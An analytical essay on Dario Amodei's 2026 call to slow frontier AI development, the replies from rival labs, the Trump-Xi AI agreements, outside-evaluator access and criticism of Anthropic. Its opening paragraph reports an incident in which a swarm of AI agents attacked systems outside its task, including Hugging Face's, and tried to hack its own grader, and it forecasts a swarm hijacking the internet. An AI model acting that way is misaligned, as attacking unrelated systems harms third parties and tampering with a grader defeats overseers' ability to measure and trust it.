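On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hack the system that graded them.

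The swarm did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

This forecast is about the technology rather than a rival, and it can change which game the companies are playing. In RAND's model, it raises c, the harm that acceleration does to everyone. With the earlier numbers, raising c from 1 to 3 turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

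Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

| Step | What it involves | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators get ongoing, employee-like access, check safety practices, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models | Each company alone; Anthropic committed at once and asked governments to require it of others |
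| Democratic coordination | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Companies in democratic countries, with government help where the law is an obstacle |
| Global coordination | Agreements with authoritarian governments, so far as anyone can verify compliance | The United States, its allies and China |

Only the first step was a specific commitment, and it does not slow development by itself, because a company can host evaluators and still race. It matters to the race mainly because the evaluators could later confirm whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down. Amodei did not say how much slower development should be. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training and that progress would "still seem fast".

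He also said he had not wanted a pause in 2023, when Musk and others called for one, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He argued that researchers can learn far more from current models, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

### A slowdown no longer than the lead

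In the essay, Amodei also argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, since those projects could pull ahead if democracies slowed by more, as newsletter writer Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?*. Amodei wrote that he agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". He expected the Chinese projects to take risks that American companies were avoiding, and thought that even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

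This condition makes the plan hard to carry out. If the American lead is six months, companies can work on safety for six extra months in total, which is a quarter to a half of the time Amodei wanted. The rest would have to come from China slowing down too or from a longer American lead, and he recommends pursuing both. In a November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he described his third step as working with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". That is consistent with Anthropic's May paper on AI leadership, which described America's task as largely to avoid squandering its advantage.

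Under this condition, forecasts about China also directly affect how fast Americans develop AI. If officials believe the lead is three months instead of nine, the permitted slowdown shrinks by six months, whether or not they are right. An exaggerated report of Chinese progress would then speed up American development just as real progress would.

Like Amodei's 2024 entente, this plan offers China little reward for restraint. The Americans would slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead, and would try to limit China's supply of chips. Bauschard warns, as Katzke and Futerman did, that Beijing might act before an American lead became permanent. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report that mentions a move against Taiwan.

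Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. A country could have the best model and still lack the factories, minerals and trained units to turn it into a drone force. He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming, when he discusses China, that the state that built the AI will control it. The contradiction is less serious than Bauschard suggests, since Amodei mentions both possibilities for China. But a Chinese system that nobody could control would not give Beijing military dominance, so the danger of losing control and the danger of Chinese dominance cannot simply be added together.

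### Agreement within a day

Altman replied within hours. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) quotes him as agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and promising to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. Musk wrote only, "Dario is right." Google's AI leadership also agreed within a day, according to *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview with Connor Martin, a former Treasury official.

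Martin thinks the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But assurance would not help in a true prisoner's dilemma. If the companies would slow down once they could trust each other, they are in a stag hunt, and the replies to Amodei could matter.

Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a rival will race. Public agreement is easy to give, so a rival might offer it 90 percent of the time if it meant to hold back and 60 percent of the time if it meant to race. By Bayes' rule, hearing it should lower the laboratory's estimate only from 90 percent to 86. Suppose instead that the rival does something expensive that it would do 80 percent of the time if it meant to hold back and only 5 percent of the time if it meant to race. The estimate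 then falls from 90 percent to 36, close to the tipping point of one-third in the original stag hunt.

By this standard, Musk's three words were worth very little. Altman offered something more costly when he said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares to the public. But a company can delay a share sale without slowing its research, and OpenAI might have had other reasons to wait in a week when AI stocks were falling.

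Anthropic kept to its plan to go public. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, treats this as a sign that Amodei's concern has limits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A leader has an obvious interest in a rule that keeps everyone in their current positions. Rivals have to judge whether someone who promises restraint will keep that promise, so the person's motives matter a great deal.

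Karpf also doubts Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator a company has invited in can publish a damaging report but cannot fine anyone or stop a training run.

Martin calls another obstacle "collective fatalism". People in the industry believe that if a technology is possible, someone will eventually invent it, so they consider an indefinite pause impractical and hope only to slow development somewhat. Altman gave much the same reason for founding OpenAI in 2015. In their appeal, the companies did not withdraw the forecast that had brought them into the race, and Amodei repeated it in November, when he called a pause infeasible and wrote that authoritarian states must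 not build AI first.

### Trump's answer and the White House accord

President Trump accepted the forecast about China but rejected the one about danger. While visiting Ireland, he dismissed slowing down as a gift to China and blamed the concern on unnamed "negative forces", according to Grech. On September 14 he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Three days later, Grech noted that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position they had just endorsed.

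Trump already knew about China, so he would probably have responded this way to any version of the essay. But Amodei had made it harder to argue with Trump. He had agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, which is the main premise of the case against slowing down, so he could dispute only how much caution the existing lead allowed.

Two weeks later, the administration accepted part of what the companies had offered. On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" (webindia123, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*, 2026). The White House was also considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super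 Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The accord is the most plausible example of the appeal influencing the government, because it came 17 days after the essay and addresses some of the same issues. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. But it deals with checking AI systems, not slowing their development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Hugging Face attack would have given the White House a reason to ask for audits even if Amodei had written nothing.

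### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington between Trump's rejection of pacing and the signing of the accord. The two leaders held their summit on September 24, and Xi left the next day. Late that night the White House published the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

The two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to set up a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for all AI because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The dialogue therefore covers AI in general, and its name does not imply that either government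 expects systems far beyond human ability.

The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. But when China's State Council confirmed the deal on Saturday, it called the same arrangements an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). This trivial disagreement shows how little the two governments had to settle to announce a deal.

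Neither arrangement obliges anyone to slow down. The White House did not define an incident, and it was unclear what the two sides would have to tell each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The Chinese government was warmer and called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

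The incident channel could still reduce the danger Xiao described of a government mistaking an AI accident for a deliberate attack. Agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could cause such an accident in another country. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough at the summit but also thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

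But neither government would learn from the channel how fast the other was developing AI. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, talk can prevent a race by revealing something about each side's motives, which a hotline for accidents does not do. The dialogue might reveal motives if officials used it to describe what they were building and why. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends using the US-China dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI's abilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. Verification would matter more than the guidelines, because without it each government would have only the other's word.

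### Did the appeal help bring about the talks?

The timing alone is weak evidence that Amodei's essay, published 12 days before the summit, contributed to the agreement. Washington and Beijing had been weighing AI talks since the spring, and the employees of leading AI companies who signed the July petition had asked for international coordination two months before their employers did. By the weekend of September 19, Bessent was discussing the incident channel with Chinese officials, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described those discussions as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. Governments can draft a short announcement in a week, but they rarely wait that long to start planning one for a state visit.

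The content of the agreement also suggests that the essay did not cause it. Amodei asked governments to coordinate on the pace of AI, whereas Trump and Xi agreed to talk and to report incidents. The Hugging Face attack more likely prompted both the essay and the agreement, since it alarmed Amodei and gave governments a practical reason to want a channel for reporting incidents. The appeal may have made AI more prominent at the summit, but the two governments would very probably have announced something similar without it.

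In October the United States and China discussed making cooperation on AI one of the results of Trump's trip to Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Two days before the leaders met, Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the meetings of APEC's senior officials, said that APEC members had reached a consensus on the safe use of AI (Stan's *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China’s Chen Xu says* (2026)).

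Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest, but not how to define it. Minimum guardrails could mean anything from a shared list of forbidden uses to a limit on training, and the two leaders will struggle to agree on limits to superintelligence without first defining it.

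Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Amodei had recommended combining talks with tighter chip controls, though the administration had been tightening and loosening those controls for its own reasons since 2025. In the terms of the Bayes example, the new restrictions gave Beijing stronger evidence of American intentions than the guardrails did, because the restrictions were a costly and easily observed action and the guardrails were a promise.

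### Twelve weeks of conduct

Within about two months, the companies had at least begun to keep the most specific promise that Altman and Amodei had both made. In October Anthropic gave six staff members of the evaluation group METR employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other outside groups. These groups publish independently, but they must let OpenAI remove confidential information, and OpenAI may ask them to delay publication.

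There is much less sign of a slowdown. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. The same month, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the benchmark score of its earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15 percent of the cost per task, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. In October, Alphabet, whose AI leaders had endorsed pacing, was still planning to increase spending significantly in 2027.

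Research automation is the most revealing measure, because it was the first of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. OpenAI reported on November 18, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, that its agents had completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. In September, OpenAI had said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

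Twelve weeks is too short to judge some of the appeal's effects. Companies plan large training runs and data centers many months ahead, so they had probably done most of the work on their autumn models before Amodei wrote. Most of the rise in automation also came before the appeal. Companies' later decisions are better evidence, and they are mixed. Companies let evaluators in, but Alphabet still planned to spend more, and OpenAI announced no change to its 2028 goal.

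Even a longer period might not settle the question. Amodei said that progress would still seem fast under his plan, so a company could release a stronger model every month and claim that it would otherwise have released two. Outsiders could test that claim only if companies committed to something measurable, such as a minimum time between finishing a model and using it for research, or a cap on the share of research that AI leads. Amodei moved toward such commitments in his November essay when he proposed that legislation include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He also wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps toward following his proposed framework voluntarily and hoped to formalize them.

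### The charge against Anthropic

On November 18 the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web described it in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. By November 24 they had counted more than 1,000 signers, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark.

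The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. They agreed that Anthropic's conduct conflicted with its words, but not on what the company should do instead, since the two groups want nearly opposite policies. The accusation would apply about as well to OpenAI, which also endorsed pacing while automating its research. Anthropic drew more criticism partly because it had claimed to be more careful than its rivals.

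Amodei's defense is what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy a leading company's good safety practices to attract employees and customers. His best evidence comes from recruiting. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says that after a few of these conversations those companies become much more interested in it. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators fits this pattern, although Altman may also have wanted to avoid looking less careful than a rival just before both companies sold shares.

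Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, centers his criticism on this concession. He argues that if Anthropic races toward superintelligence to set an example on safety, rivals will copy both the racing and the safety, and he considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low to justify that. He also cites a footnote in which Amodei accepts that a company can still set an example from second place, though a less powerful one. Anthropic could therefore give up some of its lead without losing all of its influence, and rivals would find it much harder to dismiss that as talk.
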